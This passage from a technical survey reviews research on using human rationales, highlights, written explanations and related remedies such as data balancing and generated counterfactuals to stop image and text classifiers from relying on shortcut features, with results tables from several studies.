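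When the square matched the class 95% of the time, combining the four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility for ResNet18 but lowered fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it shifted the network. A map that highlighted only the clothing would then leave out any influence the square still had.

The test itself might cause part of the fall. A network that was trained on images of clothing against a plain background may keep the same prediction for longer whichever pixels are removed, which would shrink the difference between *L*ᵢ and *M*ᵢ. But Dembinsky and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they added noise to the pixels instead of replacing them with the average colour, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

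Sufficiency probably changes behaviour more than an attribution penalty does because it doesn't depend on an explanation. A network that relies only on the square will fail on images without one, and the ordinary classification loss penalises those failures.

Sufficiency also has a weakness, because the original images stay in the training data. A network could use the square when there is one and the clothing when there isn't, and neither part of the loss would penalise it. Masked training in the X-ray experiments was stricter in this respect, because the network never saw the original images.

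### Shortcuts spread over the whole image

None of the objectives worked well against the colour cast. Sufficiency's gains there were smaller and less consistent, which is the only reason the attribution penalties came closer to matching it.

A mask marks where the network should look but not which properties of that area it should use. If the training images of shirts are tinted blue, the tint covers the shirt as well as the background, so the network can still use the colour to identify the class after the background is removed. An attribution penalty has the same problem, because a network that reads the tint from the clothing alone has faithful attributions that fall entirely inside the mask. For the same reason, the gradient penalty did nothing for the coloured digits of Rieger and colleagues.

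Shortcuts of this kind are common in medicine, where the overall look of an image can vary with the scanner or hospital. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the causes of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image, which would help explain why hiding the edges of the heart X-rays achieved so little. Randomly changing the colour or contrast of the training images would address the problem more directly, but it requires knowing which property to change.

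### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Many of these results also depend on information that a developer may not have. Viviano and colleagues normally chose λ with a validation set in which the shortcut was reversed, as it was in the test. In an appendix they repeated the experiments with a validation set that had the same correlation as the training data. They set λ to 1, since such a set can't reveal which value works. These were the results for three of the methods:

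| Training | Heart validation AUC | Heart test AUC | Pneumonia validation AUC | Pneumonia test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Masked | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Of the six kinds of training, masked training had the lowest validation score and the highest test score on both datasets, so a developer who relied on the validation score would have rejected it. Viviano and colleagues recommend validating on data from a different setting, and note that this doesn't require knowing exactly how the two settings differ. Another advantage of masked training is that it has no λ to choose.

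Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ for their main results by accuracy on the shifted test, although in an appendix they describe tuning it on the validation set. Choosing the best of five values on the test used to report accuracy makes every gain look larger than a developer could expect, and some of the 1.6 points for attribution penalties could be luck. The advantage of data augmentation over attribution penalties is more trustworthy than the size of either gain, because λ was chosen the same way for both. VISFIS is less exposed to this problem, because Ying and colleagues chose its settings on unshifted data and accuracy still improved on the shifted tests.

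## Do human rationales stop text classifiers from using shortcuts?

Researchers used highlighted text to train classifiers before neural networks became the standard method. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to label film reviews as positive or negative and to highlight the passages that justified each label. The researchers then deleted highlighted passages and trained a linear classifier to be less confident about the shortened reviews than about the originals, which made it more accurate.

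A linear classifier adds up a weight for each word, so the extra requirement means that the weights of the highlighted words must together favour the label by at least a certain amount. The requirement doesn't limit the weights of the other words, so the classifier can meet it and still rely on a director's name. The 2007 work aimed to learn more from each annotated review, and removing shortcuts is harder than that.

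### Guessing the label from half the input

Much of the later work uses language inference, the task in e-SNLI. A model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). Suppose the premise is "A man is playing the guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". The label is "contradiction", and a model can guess it without reading the premise.

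In SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, the word "sleeping" in a hypothesis predicts the label "contradiction" because of how researchers built the dataset. They showed people a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label. Most captions describe someone doing something, so an easy way to contradict one is to write that the person is asleep. A model that relied on this word would wrongly answer "contradiction" if the premise were "A man lies on a bench with his eyes closed" and the hypothesis were "The man is sleeping".

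In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), Ross, Peters and Marasović found 3,496 features in SNLI's training data that occur with a particular label more often than expected by chance. (This is Alexis Ross, not the Ross who proposed the gradient penalty.) "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" occur with contradiction, and "outdoors" occurs with entailment. The strongest feature is word overlap. If at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, the label is usually "entailment".

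These shortcuts are harder to mask than a grey square. A person explaining the guitar example would highlight "playing" and "sleeping", because the man can't do both at once, but "sleeping" is also the word that predicts the label on its own. If a model uses only "sleeping", its attributions all fall on highlighted words, even though it ignores the relation between the two sentences. The tinted photographs had a similar problem, since a mask couldn't separate the tint from the clothing.

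### Pulling attributions towards highlights

To make a text model use the highlighted words, researchers add a loss term that compares the model's score for each word with the human highlights. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared several ways of doing this. They took the word scores from one of three places:

- the gradient for each word multiplied by the word's input value
- the attention weights in the model's last layer
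- a separate extractor that learns to predict which words matter.

They also tried six ways of measuring the mismatch. Suppose a review reads "a truly dull film", a person highlights only "dull", and the model's scores for the four words are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The human scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the mean absolute error is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.45. Training reduces this error by raising the score for "dull" and lowering the others. Order loss, a looser measure, only requires every highlighted word to score higher than every other word. Here it is (0.3/0.8 − 1)², or about 0.39, and it falls to zero once "dull" scores higher than "film".

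Unlike the gradient penalty, most of these measures raise attribution on the highlighted words as well as lowering it on the rest. They treat all unhighlighted words as irrelevant, which is risky because highlights are usually incomplete. Order loss is less sensitive to missing highlights.

Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a language model of that period, on short film reviews and separately on e-SNLI. They then tested it in three ways on data unlike the training data:

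- Unseen datasets cover the same task with different material, such as restaurant reviews instead of film reviews.
- Contrast sets contain real examples with small edits that change the meaning, such as "big dog" to "small dog". A model passes only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right.
- Functional tests use sentences built from templates to check particular skills, such as handling negation or typos.

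These were the results on the original and unseen datasets when the loss used mean absolute error. The figures are accuracy for the reviews and F1 for language inference, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Short film reviews (original) | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (original) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
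| Gradient × input | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Learned extractor | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

No method significantly improved performance on the original datasets, but several did on the unseen ones. A developer who tested only on the original datasets would have concluded that the highlights did not help.

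The size of the gains is uncertain. On the long film reviews, accuracy after ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across only three runs, so one bad run could account for much of the difference. The choice of loss also mattered. With gradient scores, order loss had the best result on MNLI, at 55.3, but lowered accuracy on the long film reviews to 84.5%.

The learned extractor was the least reliable. Joshi and colleagues suspect this was because they hadn't trained it to be faithful to the model. An extractor can learn to predict which words humans highlight even if the classifier doesn't use those words, and the loss may then do little to improve the classifier.

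The contrast sets are the best evidence about shortcuts, because a shortcut often gives the same answer before and after an edit. On film reviews, models with ordinary training got the original and all its edits right for 73.9% of examples, and training with highlights raised this to more than 81% with either gradients or attention. On language inference, the same figure rose only from 16.8% to 17.5% with gradients and 18.0% with attention, although accuracy on the edited examples alone rose from 43.7% to about 52%. The highlights helped the model classify new sentence pairs but barely helped it tell when a small edit changes the label. We might expect this if the highlights contain the shortcut words.

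On the functional tests, training with gradient scores lowered the failure rate for both tasks. Attention gave mixed results, and using the learned extractor led to more errors than ordinary training did.

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the individual highlights with word lists, marking every word in a standard sentiment dictionary. With gradient scores, this gave 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on the long film reviews, almost the same as with human highlights. So most of the benefit on new reviews came from general knowledge of which words express an opinion. The word lists did worse on the functional tests, where only one of the models trained with them beat ordinary training.

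### Do the most informative highlights help most?

If highlights help because they contain the evidence for the label, those with the most evidence should help most. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) using the sufficiency score, which measures how much confidence a model loses when it sees only the highlighted words. They trained four models of similar size on 14 tasks, with a loss that pulls the last layer's attention weights towards the highlights.

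The average result improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Kamp and colleagues estimated how much the results could vary between runs, and by that estimate only about ten of the improvements were consistent. Five of those were for BERT and none were for GPT-Neo. This count is rough because each combination had only three runs.

The largest improvement they discuss was on a dataset where a model has to decide whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Highlights raised BERT's F1 by 14% when the test topics were new and by 1% when they were the same as in training. Models in this task tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics, a shortcut that highlights could plausibly discourage. But two of the other models gained nothing in either setting. Most of the 14 tasks had no such shift between training and test data, and Joshi and colleagues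 had also found little benefit in that setting.

Sufficiency did not predict which highlights would help. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient highlights tended to gain more, but the correlation of −0.49 came from only six datasets and wasn't significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed little or no such relation.

Individual examples showed the opposite pattern. Models were right more often on the 10% of examples with the highest scores, meaning the least sufficient highlights, than on the 10% with the lowest. The difference was 62 percentage points in the task where highlights had helped BERT most. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how the highlighted words interact with the rest of the text more than how informative those words are.

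Some of this pattern follows from the formula. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 when it sees only the highlighted words. If it classifies the full text correctly, giving that label 0.95, the score is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. If it misclassifies the full text, giving that label only 0.1, the score is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Correct answers therefore tend to get higher scores, however good the highlights are.

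For a dataset of hateful posts with several annotators, highlighting every word that any annotator had marked usually helped more than highlighting only the words they had all marked. A single strict annotator may leave out useful evidence.

### Models that see only the selected words

Attributions may not show what a classifier used, so some researchers build the explanation into the model. A selector takes the whole text and picks a few words, and a predictor labels the text from those words alone. The other words can't influence the predictor directly.

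The standard version, from 2016, needs no human highlights. The selector outputs a 1 or a 0 for each word, and both parts train together to make the predictions accurate. An extra loss term keeps the share of selected words near a chosen level, such as 10%, and favours unbroken phrases. This is meant to force the selector to choose the words that really determine the label.

This design doesn't stop the model from using shortcuts. In the guitar example, the selector could pick "sleeping" and the predictor could answer "contradiction", just as an ordinary model would. People could at least see that the model hadn't used the premise.

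A less visible problem is that the selector has read the whole text, so which words it selects can reveal the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a review that praised a beer's appearance. The model correctly labelled the review positive, although it had selected only a full stop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a striking case.

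Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every one contains both full stops and commas. The presence of a full stop therefore reveals nothing about the label. But suppose the selector picks a full stop from 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones, and a comma from the rest. A predictor that sees a full stop can now answer "positive" and be right 90% of the time. If *T* is the full stop, *Y* = 1 means positive and *g* is the selector, then

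P(Y = 1 | T) = 0.5, but P(Y = 1 | T selected by g) = 0.9

Joint training can strengthen an accidental pattern like this. Once the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the selector lowers the loss by choosing them even more often from positive reviews. The explanation is then faithful in the sense that the predictor used only the full stop, but the reasons for calling the review positive are hidden in the selector.

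To show that such patterns occur, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick 10% of the words, with no reward for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same selections, so Liu and colleagues argue that the selections contained little real sentiment.

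This evidence is weaker than it seems. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may just have memorised fragments of the training data. The second was never trained on text with 90% of the words missing, which may partly explain its low score, as with the erasure tests.

A more convincing test uses an attacker, a second selector that picks text to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat full stops as positive, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. These attacks succeeded very often against the standard model. Training the predictor to give each label the same probability for the attacker's selections cut the success rate to about half, which is chance with two labels.

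On reviews of a beer's appearance, this training raised accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8% and the F1 score for overlap between the selected words and human highlights from 48.8 to 57.8. On reviews of hotel service, overlap rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. The standard model was almost always right about the hotels even though people had highlighted only about a third of the words it selected, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the mismatch.

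Liu and colleagues ran each of these experiments with a single random seed, and they mainly measured agreement with people. Their training method addresses only the patterns that the selector creates, not shortcuts already in the data.

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trained an extractor to match human highlights while a classifier learned the task. The extractor picks the highest-scoring words, and because each word is either picked or not, training can't differentiate through this step in the usual way. *REFER* instead estimates the gradient by running the selection twice with slightly different word scores and comparing the results.

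REFER's classifier also learns from the full text, so REFER isn't a strict select-then-predict model. Two further loss terms push the selected words to be sufficient and comprehensive. On a combined score for accuracy, agreement with people and faithfulness, REFER beat earlier methods by 11% on e-SNLI and 3% on a dataset of commonsense questions. But the faithfulness part of that score used sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which training had optimised. Hsia and colleagues showed how a model can raise both without better explanations, so this part of the improvement is hard to interpret.

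### Three places to put a written explanation

A highlight can't express that a man playing the guitar isn't asleep, but a sentence can. It is less obvious how a model should learn from that sentence. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, organised the options using the standard formula for choosing a model's parameters θ from inputs *X* and labels *Y*:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ)

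The left side is how probable a set of parameters is after seeing the data. On the right, the first factor is how well those parameters predict the labels, and p(θ), the prior, is how much we favoured them to begin with. This leaves three roles for an explanation:

- As a target, it joins *Y*, and the model learns to write the explanation as well as the label.
- As an input, it joins *X*, and the model reads it before answering.
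- As a prior, it changes p(θ), so that training favours some parameters over others.

Attribution penalties belong to the last group because they favour parameters that give certain features little influence. The 2007 method for film reviews also belongs to this group.

When Hase and Bansal reviewed the field in 2021, studies that used written explanations as targets had found no improvement in accuracy. They called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without changing how it did the task. They preferred to use explanations as inputs, but nobody will write one for each new example once the model is in use, and an explanation such as "he can't be playing and asleep" practically states the label. They therefore had the model look up explanations that people had written for other, similar training examples.

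The test used an artificial task in which the model reads 20 integers, the first of which is a code with its own explanation. In one example, the code is 962 and its explanation lists two pairs, (80, 40) and (17, 27). The second integer is 1, which means the first pair counts, so the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. There were 500 codes and 5,000 training sequences. Without explanations, the model reached about 62% accuracy, or 87% with ten times as many training sequences. When it could look up explanations, it exceeded 98%.

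Hase and Bansal then added a shortcut by making the irrelevant pair agree with the relevant one always in the training data but only half the time in the test data. The explanations no longer solved the problem, and test accuracy was about 75% even when each explanation named only the two integers that mattered. A model can get 75% by answering 1 whenever either pair indicates 1, because it is then right on every sequence where the pairs agree and on half of the others.

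The experiment isolates the ability that rationale feedback needs, which is treating an explanation as an instruction. With the shortcut in place, the training labels were consistent with using either pair, so the loss did not require the model to do this. A person would take "80, 40" to mean "count these", but the network received them as two more numbers at the end of a sequence.

The model, RoBERTa, may also have had trouble interpreting the shorter explanations. Even when the two pairs were unrelated in training, it succeeded with the full explanation but not with the one that named only the relevant integers. RoBERTa is small by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions, so a modern language model might well interpret the shorter explanation correctly.

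On three real datasets, including e-SNLI, looking up explanations did not improve accuracy at all.

### Learning to write the explanation as well as the answer

Equal accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't rule out an effect on shortcuts. Ross, Peters and Marasović trained more than 700 models to find out whether learning to write explanations changes which features a model relies on. They started from six language models in the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The tasks were language inference, with explanations from e-SNLI, and multiple-choice commonsense questions, such as where you would get a dog if you didn't have one.

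The models wrote the label before the explanation because earlier work had found this order more accurate. The explanation therefore could not influence the label it came with. It could only help by changing the models' weights during training.

For language inference, the tests included examples where the shortcut words point to the wrong label, and HANS, a set of sentence pairs where word overlap is misleading. The researchers also measured the gap between accuracy on easy examples, where the shortcuts work, and hard ones, where they fail. These are the results for the larger BART model with 1,000 training examples, where "shuffled" means that each example came with another example's explanation:

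| Test | No explanations | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Examples edited to change the label | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Hypothesis alone is misleading | 73.7 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Shortcut words are misleading | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Gap between easy and hard examples | 14.7 | −2.0 | +4.2 |

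Shuffled explanations, used as a control, made most results worse, so the small improvement from the real explanations depended on their content. By contrast, random masks reproduced all of HINT's gains on visual questions. With the real explanations, the gap between easy and hard examples shrank by only 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9, and on HANS the model did no better than guessing with or without explanations.

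With more training data, the benefit usually disappeared or reversed. In language inference with up to 100,000 examples, most models that learned to write explanations relied more on shortcuts than those that learned only the labels, although the larger BART model was an exception. Learning to write explanations made the T5 models worse on HANS at every training size, though the larger one improved on some other measures.

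Within each family, larger models generally gained more or lost less. Ross, Peters and Marasović suggest that how each family was pretrained may matter too, but they don't know why it would. Results were less consistent on the commonsense questions. These contain far fewer shortcut words, 43 compared with 3,496, so explanations had less to correct.

The kind of explanation also mattered. For the question about the dog, an explanation of the right answer is that pet shops sell animals, and an explanation of one of the wrong answers is that a rug is a floor covering. With 1,000 training examples, explaining the right answer raised accuracy on the hard questions by 2.2 points, explaining the wrong ones lowered it by 3.7, and combining the two lowered it by 1.7. Cutting the longer explanations to the same maximum length as the short ones didn't remove the harm. Ross, Peters and Marasović think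 explanations may help more when they stay close to the subject of the correct answer.

### Making the answer depend on the explanation

An explanation written after the answer is post hoc, even when the same model writes both. In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) put the explanation first and used two models. A language model with 20 billion parameters wrote an explanation for each possible answer. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, then read the question, the options and the explanations and scored each option.

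Writing an explanation for every option matters because a single explanation tends to give away one answer, which the small model could then copy instead of choosing for itself. The large model also never trained on the task's data, so it couldn't learn shortcuts from that data, though it could have learned others in its original training.

The small model could still ignore the explanations and guess from the question. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues sometimes hid the explanations during training or replaced 30% of their words with random ones. In those cases, they trained the model to be less certain by mixing the correct label with an even spread over all the options:

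new target = (1 − ε) × correct label + ε × even spread

With five options and ε = 0.5, the correct answer gets a target of 0.6 and each of the others gets 0.1. These targets raise the loss of a model that is just as confident without the explanation as with it.

This improved accuracy modestly. On one set of commonsense questions, the small model scored 58.7% without explanations, 59.5% with them and 61.7% with the additional training. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, PINTO scored 0.3 to 2.9 points higher than the better of the two alternatives in all five pairings.

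The model's dependence on the explanations was still weak. Wang and colleagues gave it explanations that the large model had written for a different, randomly chosen question with the same answer options. If the answer followed from the explanation, accuracy should have fallen sharply. It fell by 2.6 points on the commonsense questions and 1.6 points on a science dataset, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 points without the special training.

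The loss may be one reason. In the example with five options, the correct answer still has the highest target when the explanation is missing, so the model has to find that answer from the question alone. Any shortcut that helps it do this remains useful.

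## What must people know and annotate, and do other remedies work better?

To mask a shortcut, people must know about it, be able to mark it and have the time to do so. Rieger and colleagues could mask the coloured patches in their skin-lesion images because they knew about them, but the network also used rulers that no mask covered. People can also know that a photograph is tinted and still be unable to draw a mask around the tint.

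The third requirement can be modest, since masks on 5% of the images were enough in one of the experiments above and 20% in another. But the shortcuts in those experiments looked much the same in every image, whereas outlining diseased tissue on an X-ray takes an expert, and each outline is different.

### Correcting explanations one at a time

In 2019, Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which people look for shortcuts and correct them as they go. The model picks an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation, and a person checks both. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the parts of the example that the explanation wrongly treats as relevant. Ordinary labelling would miss this second case because the predicted label is correct.

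Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe two ways to train on these marks. One is the gradient penalty. The other adds copies of the example with the same label but with the marked part randomised or replaced. The second method works for any kind of model because it doesn't need gradients. The replacement can also come from other examples of the same class, but this wouldn't help if the shortcut looked the same throughout the class.

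Adding one randomised copy of each training image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82% on clothing pictures with a misleading square. Three copies per image raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. A program marked every misleading pixel correctly, which human annotators might not do.

The main test used real images of sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungal disease. The pieces of leaf lay on agar, a gel, and some of the images came from a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. On the hyperspectral images, a network distinguished healthy from infected leaves with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes). This was suspiciously high, since only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. GradCAM maps showed that the network was using the agar.

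To correct this, Schramowski and colleagues marked the background as irrelevant and retrained with a gradient penalty on the features in the network's last convolutional layer, the ones GradCAM uses. They then replaced the background in the test images to see whether the network still needed it:

| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
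| Background set to the average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction clearly helped, although how much depends on the replacement background. The corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, perhaps because it still used the agar a little or because the flat backgrounds were unfamiliar. On ordinary colour images, accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but the penalty didn't fully stop the network from using the background.

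They also corrected a network that recognised horses by a tag in the corner of the photograph. After the correction, the heat map no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Without a test on photographs where the tag no longer predicts horses, it is hard to tell how much of that fall came from losing the shortcut and how much from learning the task less well.

### Feedback on concepts instead of pixels

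In 2021, Wolfgang Stammer, Patrick Schramowski and Kersting extended interactive learning to shortcuts that a mask can't isolate. In their pictures of coloured geometric objects, one class always contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube was always grey in the training images. A mask over the cube would cover its shape as well as its colour.

One model first converts a picture into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, then classifies the picture from the table. A person can tell it to ignore a cube's grey colour without telling it to ignore the cube. This improved accuracy on test images where the cube had other colours. But somebody has to choose the properties in the table, and the model has to learn to recognise them.

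An ordinary network has no such table, but it may represent a concept as a direction in its activations. Delzer and Bender tested two methods based on this idea, which require people to say which images contain the shortcut but not where it is. The simplest way to find the direction is to take images of a single class and subtract the average activation for those without the shortcut from the average for those with it.

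The first method, P-ClArC, removes the shortcut from the activations. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *z* is the average activation of images without the shortcut, each activation *a* becomes

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

Every image then has the same value along *v*, so later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart. The second method, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

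(∇ₐf(a) · v)²

This method applies the gradient penalty to a concept instead of masked pixels. It can act on a colour cast or a person's gender, which no mask could isolate. But it shares some of the gradient penalty's gaps, and the network may also represent the shortcut in another direction.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Interactive learning only works if people can recognise the shortcut in an explanation. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether post-hoc explanations reveal shortcuts to people who don't already know what to look for. They trained networks that verifiably relied on planted shortcuts, then tried to expose the shortcuts with attributions, tests for concepts, and rankings of the training examples that mattered most to a prediction. These explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the shortcut, especially when it was hard to see, such as a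 blurred background. Attributions also sometimes made a network appear to rely on a shortcut when it didn't.

The agar was an easier case, since it covered a visible region and the high accuracy had already made the researchers suspicious.

Looking at heat maps one by one can also miss a shortcut that appears in only a few images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters similar heat maps so that people can inspect them in groups. Delzer and Bender used it to label which images contained known shortcuts. It was reliable only for simple drawings in which the shortcut was background brightness. On photographs of faces with a watermark, SpRAy put 30 images into one of the rare groups, and only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers had to draw most of the clusters by hand.

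On some tissue images, SpRAy picked out a black bar instead of the colour difference between hospitals. On photographs of people with and without blond hair, it often grouped images by background colour instead of gender. These results didn't correctly label the known shortcuts, but they might have helped someone searching for unknown ones. Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background colour.

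For text, a language model can propose the candidates. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model batches of unlabeled training examples and asked it for surface patterns that the task doesn't require. The model had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether a hypothesis contains a negation. They could then run the code on all the examples and keep the patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

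The first test for reliance on a pattern was whether the classifier chose the associated label too often when the pattern was present but that label was wrong. If it did, a language model edited examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checked the edits. If the classifier had relied on the pattern, its probability for the associated label should fall after the edits.

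On MNLI, the language-inference dataset, this process produced ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern had "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, and the odds of its label were ten times higher when it was present. Neither classifier relied on it, so a person who corrected every strong correlation would have wasted effort on this one.

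The edits often remove several patterns at once and can change other things, so the measured effect is at best an upper bound on what one pattern contributes. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 patterns in film reviews, mostly words that express an opinion, and found that the classifiers exploited none of them. They expected this because such words are part of the task. But the result is weak evidence about what the classifiers used, because an edit that has to preserve the sentiment will presumably replace one positive word with another, and a classifier that relies on positive words would still give the same answer.

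The method can't find shortcuts that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as topic or style. The MNLI shortcuts are well known, and the training data of the language model that proposed them may have described them. Finding them again therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a dataset that nobody had studied.

### Balancing the data

Once people know which examples contain the shortcut, they can change what the network learns without using an explanation. The skin-lesion data, for example, has four possible groups: cancerous or benign, each with or without a patch. If the groups were the same size, a patch would no longer predict the label.

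Deep feature reweighting keeps a trained network's earlier layers and retrains only the last one on balanced groups. It assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Another method, Group DRO, trains all the layers and concentrates on the group with the highest average loss:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of average loss(θ, g)

In practice, it gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high. Neither method would work without changes on the skin lesions, because the group of cancers with a patch is empty.

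Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns to form the groups automatically. On a dataset of toxic comments, retraining BERT's last layer on these groups raised its accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reported 70.1% with human-labelled groups. The patterns covered six of the eight identities in the human labels, such as religions and ethnic groups, but missed "male" and "female".

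On language inference, retraining the last layer was no better than ordinary training. Training BERT alongside a small model given only the patterns worked better. This setup leads BERT to learn mainly what the patterns can't explain. Combined with extra weight on rare groups, it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, the test where word overlap is misleading and guessing would give 50%.

If the rare examples don't exist, a language model can write them. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first looked for pairs of words in SNLI's hypotheses that predict a label. Each pair *w* gets a score for each label *l*:

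score = log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)]

The word pair "is sleeping" scores highly because 86% of the hypotheses that contain it are contradictions. A language model then rewrites the premise so that the label changes, without changing the hypothesis. In the earlier example, the man playing the guitar on a stage might become a man dozing on a stage, which makes "The man is sleeping" true. Two language models must both approve each rewrite. Among the resulting pairs of examples, "is sleeping" no longer predicts contradiction.

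Training on about 14,600 originals and their rewrites raised the share of test pairs where the classifier got both versions right from 63.5% to 81.0%. Training on only these examples lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary examples on each pass kept that accuracy at 88.4%, with the same gain on the pairs.

This gain is much larger than the gain of under two points that highlights gave on edited sentence pairs, but the models and tests were different. Román Jaimes also made the test pairs by the same process as the training pairs. The classifier learned to handle this kind of edit, but it might not resist a different shortcut, such as word overlap.

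### Comparing remedies on the same networks

Delzer and Bender applied five remedies to the same trained image networks. They deliberately made the task hard. Most datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, and each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images.

The fifth remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, starts by changing each image just enough for the network to change its answer. Suppose the network labels a face "not smiling" until an image generator makes the watermark bolder, and then labels it "smiling". A teacher, who could be a human expert, says that the person still isn't smiling. The method then adds the new image to the training data as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the kind of example the dataset lacked. The explanation here is the change to the image and the network's response to it, so the method doesn't rely on an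 attribution.

The table gives the average of the accuracies on the four groups when people had correctly labelled the shortcut. (The last method doesn't use those labels.)

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
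| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumours, hospital's image colour | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

Generated images gave the best result on six of the nine datasets. The method can also work when a group is empty, as with the skin lesions. But it failed on one version of the tumour images, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The generated images looked plausible, and Delzer and Bender couldn't find out what was wrong.

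The comparison gives this method an advantage because its teacher, a network trained on balanced data, supplied information that the other methods didn't have. A human teacher would have to judge 4,000 images, four generated from each of 1,000 originals, whereas the other methods need at most 1,000 labels for the shortcut.

Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage. It works best with data that the network hasn't seen, but for most datasets Delzer and Bender gave it only 32 images from the training set. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, so there was little left to learn. On the follicle dataset, it had 372 images and came second. With more examples of the rare groups, the gap between the methods might be much smaller.

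Having only two validation images per rare group also made it hard to choose settings. When the labels for the smiling faces came from SpRAy, RR-ClArC's score fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. One of its 20 best settings on the validation data would have scored about as well as RR-ClArC did with the correct labels, but a worse setting ranked higher on that data. RR-ClArC was affected most because it has many settings to tune.

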